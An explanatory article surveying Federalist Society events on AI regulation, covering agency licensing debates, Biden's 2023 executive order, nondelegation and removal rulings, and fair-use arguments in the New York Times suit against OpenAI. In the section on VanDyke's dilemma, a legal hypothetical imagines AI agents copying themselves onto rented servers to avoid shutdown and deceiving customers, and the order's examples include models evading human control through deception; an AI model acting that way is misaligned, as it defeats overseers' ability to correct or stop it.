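# Federalist Society forums and panels on AI regulation

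## What the Federalist Society is and what it has recorded on AI

The Federalist Society for Law and Public Policy Studies is an American network of conservative and libertarian lawyers. Law students founded it in 1982, and it now has chapters at law schools and for practising lawyers, as well as practice groups that each cover a field of law. According to the description of its *FedSoc Events* podcast, the Society was founded on the principles that the state exists to preserve freedom, that the separation of powers is central to the Constitution, and that judges should say what the law is, not what it should be. Much of the Society's public work consists of debates, panels and lectures, which it records and puts online.

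Since 2023, many of these recordings have dealt with artificial intelligence. Speakers have argued about whether AI needs its own federal regulator, whether President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI went too far, whether companies may train models on copyrighted work, and whether Congress should override the AI laws that states are passing.

### Why the events matter

The Society has no official power, so its events draw their influence from the people who take part. At its 2026 National Lawyers Convention, the latest of its annual gatherings in Washington, nine federal appeals judges moderated sessions, the White House Counsel sat for an interview, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio gave a memorial lecture. Student chapter presidents introduced many of the speakers, and practising lawyers could earn up to twelve hours of continuing education credit.

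The speakers on the AI recordings come from the same circles. All three panellists at the Society's June 2023 forum on AI regulation were law clerks, the young lawyers who help judges research cases and draft opinions. Two of them worked for Judges Steven Menashi and Gregory Katsas, who moderated panels at the 2026 convention. Keith Sonderling spoke at a June 2024 forum as a member of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law on workplace discrimination. According to a Federalist Society biography, the Senate confirmed him as Deputy Secretary of Labor in March 2025. Some of the speakers were making policy at the time or went on to make it, though it would be hard to trace any ruling or regulation to a particular panel.

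### Forums, podcasts, symposia and convention panels

The most common format is the forum, formerly called a teleforum, an online discussion produced by the Society's practice groups. The Society describes the aim of its *FedSoc Forums* podcast as balanced conversation. In *New Voices in Administrative Law* (June 2023), a staff member opened the call by saying that all opinions were the speakers' own. The moderator then gave each guest time for opening remarks, and listeners typed their questions. *AI Policy Roundup* (2024), on Biden's order, followed the same routine.

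Both of those event pages include a transcript, as does the page for *AI Meets Copyright*, a forum on the *New York Times* lawsuit against OpenAI. For the 2025 forums *AI Training vs. Copyright Law* and *America's AI Action Plan*, the Society posted video and audio without a transcript. It did the same for two undated forums, *How Does AI Affect Rulemaking?* and *Emerging Issues in the Use of Generative AI*, which is about lawyers' use of chatbots. Readers can therefore check a speaker's exact words in a transcript for the 2023 and 2024 events, but have to listen to the recordings for most later ones.

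Podcasts from the Regulatory Transparency Project, the Society's programme on regulation, usually have fewer speakers. In its Tech Roundup series, two to four specialists discuss recent news, as the legal academics Kevin Frazier and Aram Gavoor did in *Tech Roundup Episode 26* on the second Trump administration's AI policy. Some episodes bring together people who already agree. Technology Liberation Front's *Does the US Need a New AI Regulator* (2023) lists a podcast of 26 May 2023 with the policy analysts Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, as well as an article against AI licensing that they published together ten days later. The R Street Institute's page for *Tech Roundup Episode 27* describes something closer to a debate, on a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

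A symposium is a one-day event at a Washington hotel, with several panels on one theme. The Society has held two that bear on AI, *The Future of Law in an AI World* (2024) and the *2025 National Security and AI Symposium*. Convention panels are held at the three-day November meeting, usually last about 75 minutes, and reach the Society's largest audience. *Showcase Panel 3* (2025), on AI and the law, is the only convention panel in the table below that is entirely about AI.

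The formats overlap. For example, the Federalist Society presented one panel on AI and employment discrimination, with Sonderling among the speakers, both as an event and as an episode of its *Deep Dive* podcast.

### The main recordings

The table gives each speaker's employer as the Society listed it or, where known, the speaker's employer at the time. The entries for the two later Tech Roundup episodes come from a Federalist Society list of events.

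| Date | Title | Format | Speakers and employers | Published as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2023 | The Future of AI Regulation | Podcast | Neil Chilson (later Abundance Institute), Adam Thierer (R Street Institute) | Audio |
| 13 June 2023 | New Voices in Administrative Law | Forum | Eli Nachmany, Laura Stanley, Seanhenry VanDyke (clerks to federal judges); moderator Aram Gavoor (George Washington University) | Video, transcript |
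| 12 March 2024 | AI Meets Copyright | Forum | Charles Duan (American University), Zvi Rosen (Southern Illinois University), Steven Tepp (RightsClick); moderator John Moran (Holland & Knight) | Transcript |
| 6 June 2024 | AI Policy Roundup | Forum | Johnathan Smith (MacArthur Justice Center), Keith Sonderling (EEOC), Adam Thierer (R Street); moderator Aram Gavoor (George Washington University) | Video, audio, transcript |
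| 8 October 2024 | The Future of Law in an AI World | Symposium | 23 speakers, among them Chilson (Abundance Institute), Kevin Frazier (St. Thomas University), Gavoor (George Washington University) and Thierer (R Street) | Video |
| 2025 | Tech Roundup 26 | Podcast | Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), Aram Gavoor (George Washington University) | Audio |
| 2025 | Tech Roundup 27 | Podcast | Scott Babwah Brennen, Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), Adam Thierer (R Street) | Audio |
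| July 2025 | AI Training vs. Copyright Law | Forum | Meredith Rose (Public Knowledge), Zvi Rosen (University of New Hampshire), Regan Smith (News/Media Alliance) | Video, audio |
| 2025, July or later | America's AI Action Plan | Forum | Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute), Mario Loyola (Heritage Foundation), Asad Ramzanali (Vanderbilt University); moderator Kevin Frazier (University of Texas) | Video, audio |
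| 14 October 2025 | National Security and AI Symposium | Symposium | AI panels: Ben Buchanan (Johns Hopkins), Michael Groen (retired general), McDaniel Wicker (Babel Street), Zack Cooper (American Enterprise Institute), Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), James Lewis (Center for Strategic and International Studies), Morgan Plummer (Americans for Responsible Innovation), Marc Rotenberg (Center for AI and Digital Policy); moderators Adam White (American Enterprise Institute), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute) | Video |
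| November 2025 | AI for the Law, and Law for AI | Convention panel | Ryan Bangert (Alliance Defending Freedom), James Burnham (xAI and X), Mike Trinh (OpenAI), Tobi Young (Saronic Technologies), Judges Jennifer Elrod and Kevin Newsom (federal appeals courts), Gabriel Powell (Notre Dame student chapter) | Audio |
| About the end of 2025 | Tech Roundup 29 | Podcast | Charlie Bullock (Institute for Law & AI), Neil Chilson (Abundance Institute), Kevin Frazier (University of Texas) | Audio |
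| Late 2025 or 2026 | Tech Roundup 30 | Podcast | Graham Dufault (The App Association), Kevin Frazier (University of Texas), Jennifer Huddleston (Cato Institute), Clare Morell (Ethics and Public Policy Center) | Audio |
| 13 November 2026 | Bork Memorial Lecture | Convention lecture | Joe Lonsdale (8VC); moderator Judge Amul Thapar (federal appeals court) | Video |
| 14 November 2026 | Panel 7, on the administrative state | Convention panel | Reeve Bull (Fulcrum Foundation), GianCarlo Canaparo (Justice Department), David Fotouhi (Environmental Protection Agency), May Mailman (Independent Women's Law Center), Matthew Stephenson (Harvard); moderator Judge Steven Menashi (federal appeals court) | Video |
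| Undated | Emerging Issues in the Use of Generative AI | Forum | Laurin Mills (Werther & Mills), Philip Sechler (Alliance Defending Freedom), Eugene Volokh (Hoover Institution); moderator Judge Brantley Starr (federal district court) | Video, audio |
| Undated | How Does AI Affect Rulemaking? | Forum | J. Kennerly Davis (formerly Hunton Andrews Kurth), John Nay (Norm Ai), Catherine Sharkey (New York University); moderator Daniel Flores (House of Representatives staff) | Video, audio |

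Many of the entries feature the same few people. Frazier took part in seven of the seventeen, Chilson in five, and Thierer and Gavoor in four each. Company lawyers also appear repeatedly at the live events. Trinh of OpenAI, for instance, joined staff from Microsoft, Cognizant and the US Chamber of Commerce on a separate panel that the Federalist Society lists as "Everyone v. AI".

### The symposium of October 2024

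The Society's most deliberate attempt to produce legal thinking on AI was the symposium at the Mayflower Hotel on 8 October 2024. The call for papers sought work "grounded in conservative legal principles", from which an editorial committee was to pick eight winners and eight runners-up. Judge Stephen Vaden of the US Court of International Trade opened the day. Each of the four panels then discussed two papers, and a commenter responded to them.

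On one morning panel, two papers dealt with generative AI, free speech and election integrity. On the next, Roger Alford of Notre Dame examined competition in generative AI and its relation to national security, and Zvi Rosen drew on the history of copyright registration for guidance on works made with AI.

The afternoon panels were about government. Brent Skorup of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Anastasia Boden had written about how AI could help people reach legal services and the regulations that stand in the way. Frazier's paper described a hypothetical world in which AI drives the substance of federal agency decisions. The last panel paired a paper on state AI laws with one by Sarah Hunt of the Rainey Center, another think tank, who treated faster permits for critical minerals as a matter of national security.

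An hour-long luncheon panel between these sessions was titled "It's the End of the World as We Know It?" Judge Amul Thapar moderated, and the speakers were Matthew Feeney of the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank; Jennifer Huddleston of Cato; and Ryan Bangert of Alliance Defending Freedom, a Christian legal organisation. The Federalist Society published descriptions of the papers for the other panels, but for this one it posted only the title, the names and a video. The title suggests catastrophic risk, but without a summary or transcript it is poor evidence of what the speakers argued.

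The choice of guests is more informative. None of the three panellists worked for an organisation devoted to AI risk. Frazier, who then directed the Center for Law and AI Risk, spoke about agencies after lunch. Extreme risk does come up in the transcript of *New Voices in Administrative Law*, where VanDyke asked how Congress could prepare a regulator for dangers nobody can yet describe.

### "No position", and who gets invited

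The Society ends its forum pages with a notice that it "takes no position on particular legal or public policy issues". On its *Morgan Plummer* page, which lists that speaker's appearances, it adds that taking part implies no endorsement. The symposium's call for papers is in some tension with these notices, because the organisers asked for work on conservative principles and wrote that conservative voices should be at the forefront of the debate on AI.

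The two statements can both be true, because the Society did not endorse any paper's conclusion, and authors who share its principles can still disagree about what Congress should do. But the notice only identifies whose opinion a listener is hearing. The guest lists are better evidence of whether the speakers represent the range of opinion on AI.

One rough test is to count the entries with a speaker who had served in a Democratic administration or who worked for a consumer or AI-policy advocacy group outside the right. Four of the seventeen pass:

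- *AI Policy Roundup* included Johnathan Smith, who had recently left a senior civil rights post in Biden's Justice Department.
- *AI Training vs. Copyright Law* included Meredith Rose of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group.
- *America's AI Action Plan* included Asad Ramzanali, a former chief of staff at Biden's White House science office.
- The 2025 symposium included Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, as well as Rotenberg and Plummer.

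The count depends on the criteria used. Including Duan would make it five, since he once ran a project at Public Knowledge, but he also worked at R Street, which favours light regulation. Academics such as Sharkey and Stephenson are hard to place by employer alone. Copyright also divides people along other lines, because it sets technology companies against publishers and artists. All four entries date from June 2024 or later, and three are from 2025. At each of the three forums, the outside critic was one of three panellists, which is enough for a real exchange but leaves that critic outnumbered when the other two agree. None of the podcasts meets the criteria, and neither does the 2024 symposium.

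### The 2026 convention and the Stanford symposium

The theme of the convention of 12 to 14 November 2026 was the 250th anniversary of American independence, and the organisers named most sessions after phrases in the Declaration of Independence. AI was a topic in two of them but had no panel of its own.

The Bork Memorial Lecture, "Consent of the Governed", featured the venture investor Joe Lonsdale, with Judge Thapar as moderator. The Federalist Society programme listed questions about whether AI will help citizens oversee their government or concentrate power in systems beyond public control, what people lose when they hand their thinking to algorithms that may be biased or make things up, and whether popular sovereignty allows legislators and judges to rely on AI or even defer to it. The next day, Panel 7, on the growth of federal agencies, was to consider whether AI would help rein them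 in or make them more powerful. Two serving officials, from the Justice Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, sat on the panel.

The published description of the panel on state sovereignty does not mention AI, although the dispute over state AI laws would seem to fit there. The omission probably means little, because the programme was planned so closely around the anniversary. Still, the emphasis changed noticeably from 2025, when the panel included lawyers from OpenAI and xAI, to 2026, when the questions were mostly about AI's effects on government itself.

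Student members went further into the policy disputes. The Stanford Federalist Society (2026), the chapter at Stanford Law School, held a day-long symposium on law and AI on 11 April 2026. Its sessions covered free speech and liability, the large AI companies, and the work of judges. In Stanford Law School's *Pillar 2* (2026), Bullock and Frazier debated preemption, which is when federal law displaces state law. In Stanford Law School's *Pillar 3* (2026), Chief Judge Elrod and OpenAI's Trinh, who had shared a convention panel five months earlier, discussed how AI is changing litigation and legal interpretation.

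In their invitation, the students described a closing debate on whether the Society's principles imply accelerating AI or regulating it. The schedule listed a slightly different resolution, that AI benefits individual liberty rather than hampering it. The national Society has also advertised a lunch roundtable, "Foot on the Gas?", on whether to accelerate or decelerate AI.

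## Should a federal agency regulate AI? The 2023 forum and Biden's executive order

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate Judiciary Committee for a new agency to license the most capable AI systems. Microsoft and OpenAI published fuller proposals about a week later. At the Federalist Society forum of 13 June 2023, Laura Stanley summarised the proposals as requiring a developer to get approval before a large training run, test the model and assess its risks before release, and monitor it afterwards.

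Licensing is stricter than most product regulation because sellers need permission first, and selling without a licence is illegal even if the product harms nobody. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer discussed the hearing in the Federalist Society podcast *Tech Roundup Episode 18* of 26 May 2023. They covered options from voluntary transparency to licensing and a global regulator, and asked whether existing regulators already had the tools they needed.

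Thierer explained his objection to licensing at a Federalist Society forum a year later. Developers would be guilty until proven innocent, he said, and would need a "permission slip" to innovate. He credited America's lead in digital technology to the opposite approach, and said that Europe had little left to export in this field except regulation. He also feared that the wrong policy would help China. The comparison with Europe is weaker than he made it sound, since the two economies differ in many ways besides regulation. But he was right that any licensing scheme, however light, puts the burden of proof on the developer.

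### Stanley's case for presidential control

Stanley saw strong arguments that existing law could manage AI risks. But she expected the calls for a new agency to continue, so she discussed how Congress should design one. She advised letting the president appoint and easily remove its leaders, and having its rules reviewed by OIRA, the White House office that reviews most agencies' draft rules. The two recommendations were linked in 2023 because OIRA did not review the rules of independent agencies, whose heads the president could dismiss only for cause.

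One of Stanley's worries was regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its interests. Senators had praised Altman for requesting regulation of his industry, but she was less impressed, because established firms often favour rules that hold back competitors. A licensing process that OpenAI could easily afford might keep a start-up out of the market. She argued that OIRA review makes capture harder, since an agency has to justify its rule by costs and benefits, and other agencies examine it.

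Stanley also expected nearly every agency to want a say on AI. The Environmental Protection Agency, where she had worked, was already looking into the energy use of cryptocurrency. She thought OIRA could catch duplicate rules before they piled up. Independent agencies can argue their own positions in court, so the government might take contradictory positions.

Presidential control also has drawbacks. Stanley acknowledged that Congress has more control over independent agencies, through budgets and hearings, and OIRA review gives companies one more place to lobby. Listeners heard a good case for presidential control but very little against it, because nobody on the panel defended an independent agency. The moderator, Aram Gavoor, had once advised OIRA's head and said he tended to favour its review.

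### Which systems would the law cover?

Seanhenry VanDyke asked how the law would identify the systems that need regulating. Nobody at the Senate hearing could say how capable a system should be before it needs a licence, and it is hard to distinguish ChatGPT from the algorithms in a search engine or Google Maps. VanDyke thought Congress should define the boundary anyway. Otherwise the agency might start with chatbots and end up regulating smart-home devices. Lawsuits over the boundary could also last for decades, as they have over the phrase "waters of the United States" in the Clean Water Act.

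Eli Nachmany reached a similar conclusion by looking at existing laws. Congress wrote most of them without AI in mind, and he expected agencies to want a role whether or not a statute gave them one. The Supreme Court had ruled against stretching statutes this way in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress, not just a vague old statute, to decide matters of vast importance.

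Nachmany granted that AI looks like the clearest example of a subject that needs flexible, expert regulators, but held that the Constitution leaves the basic choice to Congress, even though Congress might not act. He suggested that, in the meantime, people should be careful about the data they give AI companies.

### VanDyke's dilemma

VanDyke then turned to the dangers that nobody can yet describe. His argument runs as follows:

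1. Some serious risks from AI will be ones that Congress did not foresee when it wrote the law.
2. If the law lists only known risks, a court may treat a new one as a major question that Congress never clearly gave to the agency. The agency then cannot act.
3. If the law covers whatever risks may arise, it may violate the nondelegation doctrine, which forbids Congress to hand its lawmaking power to an agency without a guiding principle.
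4. Congress therefore cannot empower an agency in advance to deal with major risks that are still unknown.

VanDyke said the claim about open-ended laws holds only if the Supreme Court adopts something like the stricter nondelegation test that Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed in *Gundy v. United States* (2019).

Suppose Congress wrote that an agency "may make rules to stop AI systems from discriminating unlawfully, interfering with elections or deceiving consumers." Some years later, AI agents start copying themselves onto rented servers to avoid shutdown. The agency reasons that the hidden copies deceive paying customers, so it requires every AI developer to get a licence. A court would probably strike down the requirement, because Congress gave no sign that a phrase about consumers let the agency license a whole industry.

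Suppose Congress had instead written, "The agency may make any rule it considers necessary to protect the public from AI." This clearly covers the self-copying agents, but it also covers almost everything else, from spam filters to the number of models a company may train, and Congress has decided none of those questions. On Gorsuch's approach, a court would probably strike down the statute itself, and the agency would lose all its power over AI rather than a single rule.

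Congress could partly avoid this dilemma by describing a type of danger without listing every example. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), takes this approach. It defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples include helping with biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A statute with a similar definition could cover the self-copying agents but not spam filters, though it would still miss a serious harm of a quite different type.

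VanDyke suggested that Congress keep the power to adapt for itself, through a permanent subcommittee on AI with expert staff. He cited the 1996 internet law, saying that Congress concentrated on child sexual exploitation and afterwards had little will to deal with privacy and online fraud. The example partly counts against his proposal, because by his own account Congress had lacked the will to act. A subcommittee would give Congress more knowledge, but both houses would still have to pass a bill.

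### How far existing powers reach

Stanley replied that agencies already have a good deal of power over AI. Regulators of cars, medical devices and consumer products can recall defective products, including software, and she noted that the road-safety regulator had recalled Tesla's self-driving system. Consumer-protection law also covers deceptive algorithms. She was not convinced that the major questions doctrine would stop agencies from using these powers.

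Most of them, however, work after a product has reached the market. Stanley distinguished these cases from weapons and existential risks, which call for action beforehand, and suggested that an office within an existing agency could handle those risks. That office would need its own legal authority, so VanDyke's dilemma remains for the gravest risks.

### Whether to wait

Gavoor asked about the risks of letting the market develop AI for longer before the government stepped in. Stanley said nobody could predict the benefits or the dangers, and warned that restrictions might drive AI use underground. She cited Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. According to Stanley, Italian coders' output fell by 50% for two business days, then recovered because they had bypassed the ban.

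The evidence for this comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky. They collected the public activity of more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared users in Italy with users in Austria and France before and after the ban. If output changed only in Italy, the ban was the likely cause.

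Their results support a narrower claim than Stanley's. The 50% is the drop in the chance that a user published a release, a version of a program ready for others to install. That chance averaged 2.4%, and the ban lowered it by about 1.2 percentage points. The drop appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. Even for them, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in total activity or in broader measures of output, and the effect on releases had faded by the next three business days they examined.

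The evidence on bypassing the ban is also indirect. Italians searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can disguise a user's location, and used the anonymity network Tor more. But those figures cover the general population, so the idea that programmers recovered by these means is only a plausible guess. *Beyond Code* (2025), a later study that used the same ban, estimated that developers' productivity immediately fell by 8.7%.

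Italy had also blocked a released service that remained available in other countries. A licensing law would apply to developers before they released a model, when users could not yet reach it through a VPN. The Italian case is therefore better evidence about national bans on access than about the licensing proposals of May 2023.

VanDyke agreed that AI was unpredictable but saw a risk in waiting. The clean air and water laws of the 1970s were notoriously hard to put into effect, he said, partly because industries that had been developing for decades had to cut back. A framework for AI would be easier to impose before the industry matured. The comparison is imperfect because developers replace their models much more often than factories replace their equipment, but companies that have built their business on unregulated AI would still have reason to resist. Nachmany saw merit in both positions.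 A small chance of disaster might justify severe rules, he said, but foreign adversaries would go on using AI for their own ends.

### What the Supreme Court has ruled since

VanDyke feared that an agency would expand its power, partly because courts were supposed to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, even on the limits of its own power. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. This would make it harder for an AI agency to extend its authority to search engines. But a vague law would still lead to years of litigation, so VanDyke's advice to define the covered systems is still sound.

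He had also warned Congress against novel agency structures, citing an appeals court decision against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of from yearly votes in Congress. The Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in May 2024, so unusual funding is less of a danger to a new agency than he suggested.

The ruling that matters most for his dilemma came on 27 June 2025. The Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold the Federal Communications Commission's power to run the contribution scheme that funds universal telephone and internet service, according to SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research*. The Court's opinion in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* keeps the traditional test, which requires Congress to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's authority. Gorsuch dissented. The Court had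 not used the nondelegation doctrine since 1935, according to E&E News' *Supreme Court upholds agency power*. VanDyke's condition has therefore not been met, and even the open-ended hypothetical statute might survive.

An open-ended AI law would be risky, however. The main opinions in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* agree that a wider grant of power needs tighter limits, as the law blog Notice & Comment points out, and power over all AI would be very wide. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Loper Surfaces in FCC v. Consumers' Research* explains that Justice Elena Kagan also eased the constitutional problem by reading the telephone law narrowly. A court could save an open-ended AI law in the same way, by reading it so narrowly that it no longer covered the new danger.

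The panel's warnings about independent agencies proved correct. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will, and overruled the 1935 precedent that had protected them. VanDyke had expected courts to treat licensing and auditing as executive work. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) is consistent with that expectation. It lists making rules for private parties, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers.

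Stanley had recommended presidential control as the better option, and it is now probably the only option for an agency with licensing powers. President Trump had already extended OIRA review to independent agencies through Executive Order 14215 of February 2025. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress could still slow an agency down by requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote, though this would somewhat reduce the agency's ability to act. Presidential control may also help an AI agency in a nondelegation case. SCOTUSblog reported that in 2025 Justice Brett Kavanaugh left open whether he would judge a delegation to an independent agency differently.

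### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023 without waiting for Congress to act. By Gavoor's count, it called for more than a hundred actions by at least twenty agencies. Its eight principles covered safety, competition, workers, civil rights, consumer protection, privacy, the government's own use of AI and international leadership. The order did not bind independent regulatory agencies such as the FTC, because its definition of "agency" excluded them.

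Section 4.2 placed the most direct duties on companies. Developers of dual-use foundation models had to report to the government on their training runs, who owned the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and the results of safety tests. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, this applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Nobody at the Senate hearing had offered a figure of this kind. The duties did not require companies to get permission to train or release a model.

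To collect information about AI models, Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps presidents secure supplies for national defence. In *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) argued that Biden had exceeded his authority under the act because collecting information produces no goods. Presidents had previously used the act for minerals, an oil pipeline and ventilators. Mehra applied the same standard in criticising Trump's use of the act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic.

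The act lets a president collect information to administer it and to study industry, and Mehra accepted that this was plausibly Biden's basis. The brief presents labelling AI content and preventing discrimination as purposes of the reporting duties, but those aims come from the order's opening statements of general policy. Companies had to report on models that might help with weapons or cyberattacks, a concern much closer to national defence. Biden's order was revoked before any court settled the question.

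### Three views of the order in June 2024

Seven months after Biden signed the order, Thierer said at the Federalist Society forum *AI Policy Roundup* that the administration was regulating AI indirectly, without Congress. He said officials were reading broad new powers into existing statutes, which was close to what Nachmany had warned about. Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" during which there would be no new AI commission, licensing system or sweeping liability, and 439 federal agencies would use the powers they already had.

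Keith Sonderling of the EEOC was comfortable applying existing laws to AI, because the same rules govern an employment decision whether a manager or an algorithm makes it. He saw an advantage in algorithms, because they leave a record of what the employer asked for, while investigators cannot see what a manager was thinking. He said few cases had appeared because applicants rarely know that an algorithm assessed them and generally have only 300 days to complain. On the government's shortage of technical staff, he pointed out that an executive order could tell agencies to appoint a chief AI officer but could not give them new senior posts or money.

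Johnathan Smith agreed with Thierer about patience but not about a moratorium, which he feared companies would hear as "Grab all you can". As an example of what existing law could do, he cited a settlement in which Meta agreed to change its advertising system after the Justice Department alleged that Black and white users saw different housing adverts. He admitted that his former division at the department knew little about how AI works, but said that since Biden's executive order the department had hired its first chief AI officer and set up a board on emerging technology.

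The Meta settlement supports the view that old laws can apply to AI. But Sonderling's account shows that these laws are limited because people cannot complain about an algorithm they do not know about. He expected more cases once states and foreign governments required employers to disclose their use of AI. A moratorium that blocked new disclosure rules would therefore make the existing laws harder to use.

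### The repeal and what followed

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some accounts, including James's *The Federal AI Preemption Push* (2025), attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later. Trump also attributed it to Executive Order 14179 in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025).

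The Society recorded discussions before and after the change. *AI Policy In President Trump's Second Term*, held before the inauguration, featured Chilson, Thierer and Satya Thallam of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. Thierer moderated a similar event, *What Should the Next Administration Do About AI?* The podcast *Tech Roundup Episode 26* followed after Trump took office. The Society did not advertise any of the three as a discussion of the repeal itself.

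Trump later returned to testing advanced models, but made it voluntary. Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the government asks developers to give it up to 30 days to examine new models before the developers share them with other trusted partners. The Congressional Research Service says this stops short of licensing and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. Although this testing is voluntary, the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. As of July 2026, Congress had not settled whether to make testing before release compulsory.

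## Is it legal to train AI on copyrighted work? The forums of 2024 and 2025

In December 2023 the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles without permission to build ChatGPT. The companies' main defence is fair use, a rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission or payment. Judges weigh four factors to decide whether a use is fair:

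1. The purpose and character of the use. Commercial copying counts against the copier. A "transformative" use, which gives the material a new purpose or character, counts in the copier's favour.
2. The nature of the original. Copyright protects a novel more strongly than a news report, and it does not protect facts at all.
3. How much of the original the copier took.
4. The effect on the market for the original, including whether the new product can replace it.

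Training a chatbot on copyrighted articles is a separate legal issue from what it outputs. The chatbot might never repeat an article it was trained on, or it might repeat one even though the training was lawful. At the Federalist Society forum of 12 March 2024, the law professor Charles Duan explained that the *Times* alleged infringement at three points: the companies copied articles to assemble the training data, the model itself held enough information to reproduce many of them, and ChatGPT gave users text from them. The complaint included a hundred outputs that nearly matched *Times* articles.

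### Tepp's case against OpenAI

Steven Tepp gave the fullest argument on the four fair use factors. He had worked at the US Copyright Office and co-founded RightsClick, whose software helps creators enforce their copyrights.

Tepp relied on *Warhol v. Goldsmith* (2023) for the first factor. Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, and the Supreme Court ruled that licensing the portrait to a magazine was not fair use. Before that ruling, Tepp said, some courts had let a finding of transformative use outweigh everything else. Now a judge has to weigh how different the new purpose is against how commercial the use is. He added that a product has a weak claim to be transformative if it can replace the original.

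AI companies often reply that their systems help people create new works. Tepp answered that the users create those works, by writing prompts, and that a copier cannot rely on its customers' purposes. He cited *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services*, which a copy shop lost after selling packs of course readings to students. The comparison only goes so far, because a photocopier returns the pages that someone put into it, while a language model mostly produces text that appears in none of its sources. (Whether anyone can hold copyright in such text is another matter, and the subject of the symposium paper by Zvi Rosen, who was also on the panel.)

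Tepp thought the other three factors also favoured the *Times*. The articles were largely creative, though news perhaps slightly less so, and OpenAI had copied them whole. On market harm, he pointed to substitution and to other AI companies already paying for licences. He could imagine OpenAI winning only if the court was "taken in by the cool factor".

### The Google precedents

Duan mostly set out what he expected OpenAI to argue. He listed three cases in which a company had copied whole works to build a tool and won: Google's image search, a program that detects plagiarism in student essays, and Google Books, for which Google scanned millions of volumes. In each case the judges found that the tool did not replace the works. He also noted that much of what a model takes from a newspaper is factual. He considered market harm probably the most important factor, and thought the hard question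 would be whether the value of an AI system belongs to the market for the articles it was trained on.

Rosen thought that some copying had clearly occurred and that the case would depend on whether the copying was transformative. He expected *Google v. Oracle* (2021) to be central. In that decision, the Supreme Court allowed Google to reuse parts of the Java programming language in its Android phone system.

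The panel disagreed most clearly about the Google Books decision. Tepp doubted that it was still a useful precedent after *Warhol*. Rosen thought the ruling depended on its facts, because Google showed readers short snippets and directed them to booksellers. He said ChatGPT did no such "channeling" of readers to the books.

Rosen's reading is more persuasive. In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court quoted the Google Books decision with approval, in a passage that Tepp himself read out. The Google Books decision also came from the Second Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the New York judge hearing the *Times* case. OpenAI can therefore still rely on it, but must explain how a chatbot that answers a question directly resembles a search engine that points to a book.

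### What the outputs prove

Duan described a weakness in the hundred near-copies, which looked like the best evidence for the *Times*. The newspaper had generally pasted in roughly the first half of an article to get ChatGPT to reproduce it. A reader who already has half an article is unlikely to use a chatbot instead of subscribing.

Tepp replied that text is still infringing even if it is hard to extract. He and the speaker he was answering were addressing different issues, since the difficulty of extraction matters a good deal to market harm but very little to whether the model holds copies. Rosen added that OpenAI's description of the copying as a bug should make no legal difference, though he did not think the point had come up before.

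An audience member then asked about *Sega v. Accolade*, in which a games company copied Sega's code to learn how to make games for the Sega console. The court allowed the copying because it was only a step towards a lawful product. Duan inferred that the legality of training would probably depend on whether the outputs were acceptable. Rosen accepted the principle but disagreed with how Duan applied it, because ChatGPT was producing copyrighted text. Tepp pointed out that Accolade's games did not compete with the code it had copied, whereas AI systems may compete with the writers whose work they were trained on.

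The moderator, John Moran, posed a hypothetical without computers, in which a company takes the *Times* archive to a warehouse and hires staff to answer customers' questions from it.

- Rosen said this was close to a library, which is lawful, until the staff start handing out copies or pasting sentences together.
- Duan said that ChatGPT was more like a reference desk that occasionally hands over an exact copy and occasionally makes something up.
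- Tepp answered that Congress had written specific exemptions for libraries, and that even libraries cannot take whatever they want without paying.

### The dispute over licences

Rosen predicted that the parties would probably agree on a licence, as OpenAI already had with the Associated Press. Duan was less sure that licensing could replace free copying, since models work well partly because they train on such a wide range of text. Developers had once relied on old books and the emails of Enron, a bankrupt energy company, and the resulting systems had strange biases. Tepp took this as proof of how valuable the copyrighted works were. He said AI companies pay for Nvidia chips, electricity and programmers, so they could pay writers too.

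More deals have followed. OpenAI and Disney announced a partnership in December 2025, which the law professor Matthew Sag described as a marriage between generative AI and the old media. But Sag has also argued that licensing content cannot solve AI's training-data problem. A company can negotiate with Disney or a newspaper group much more easily than with the millions of people who have written something online.

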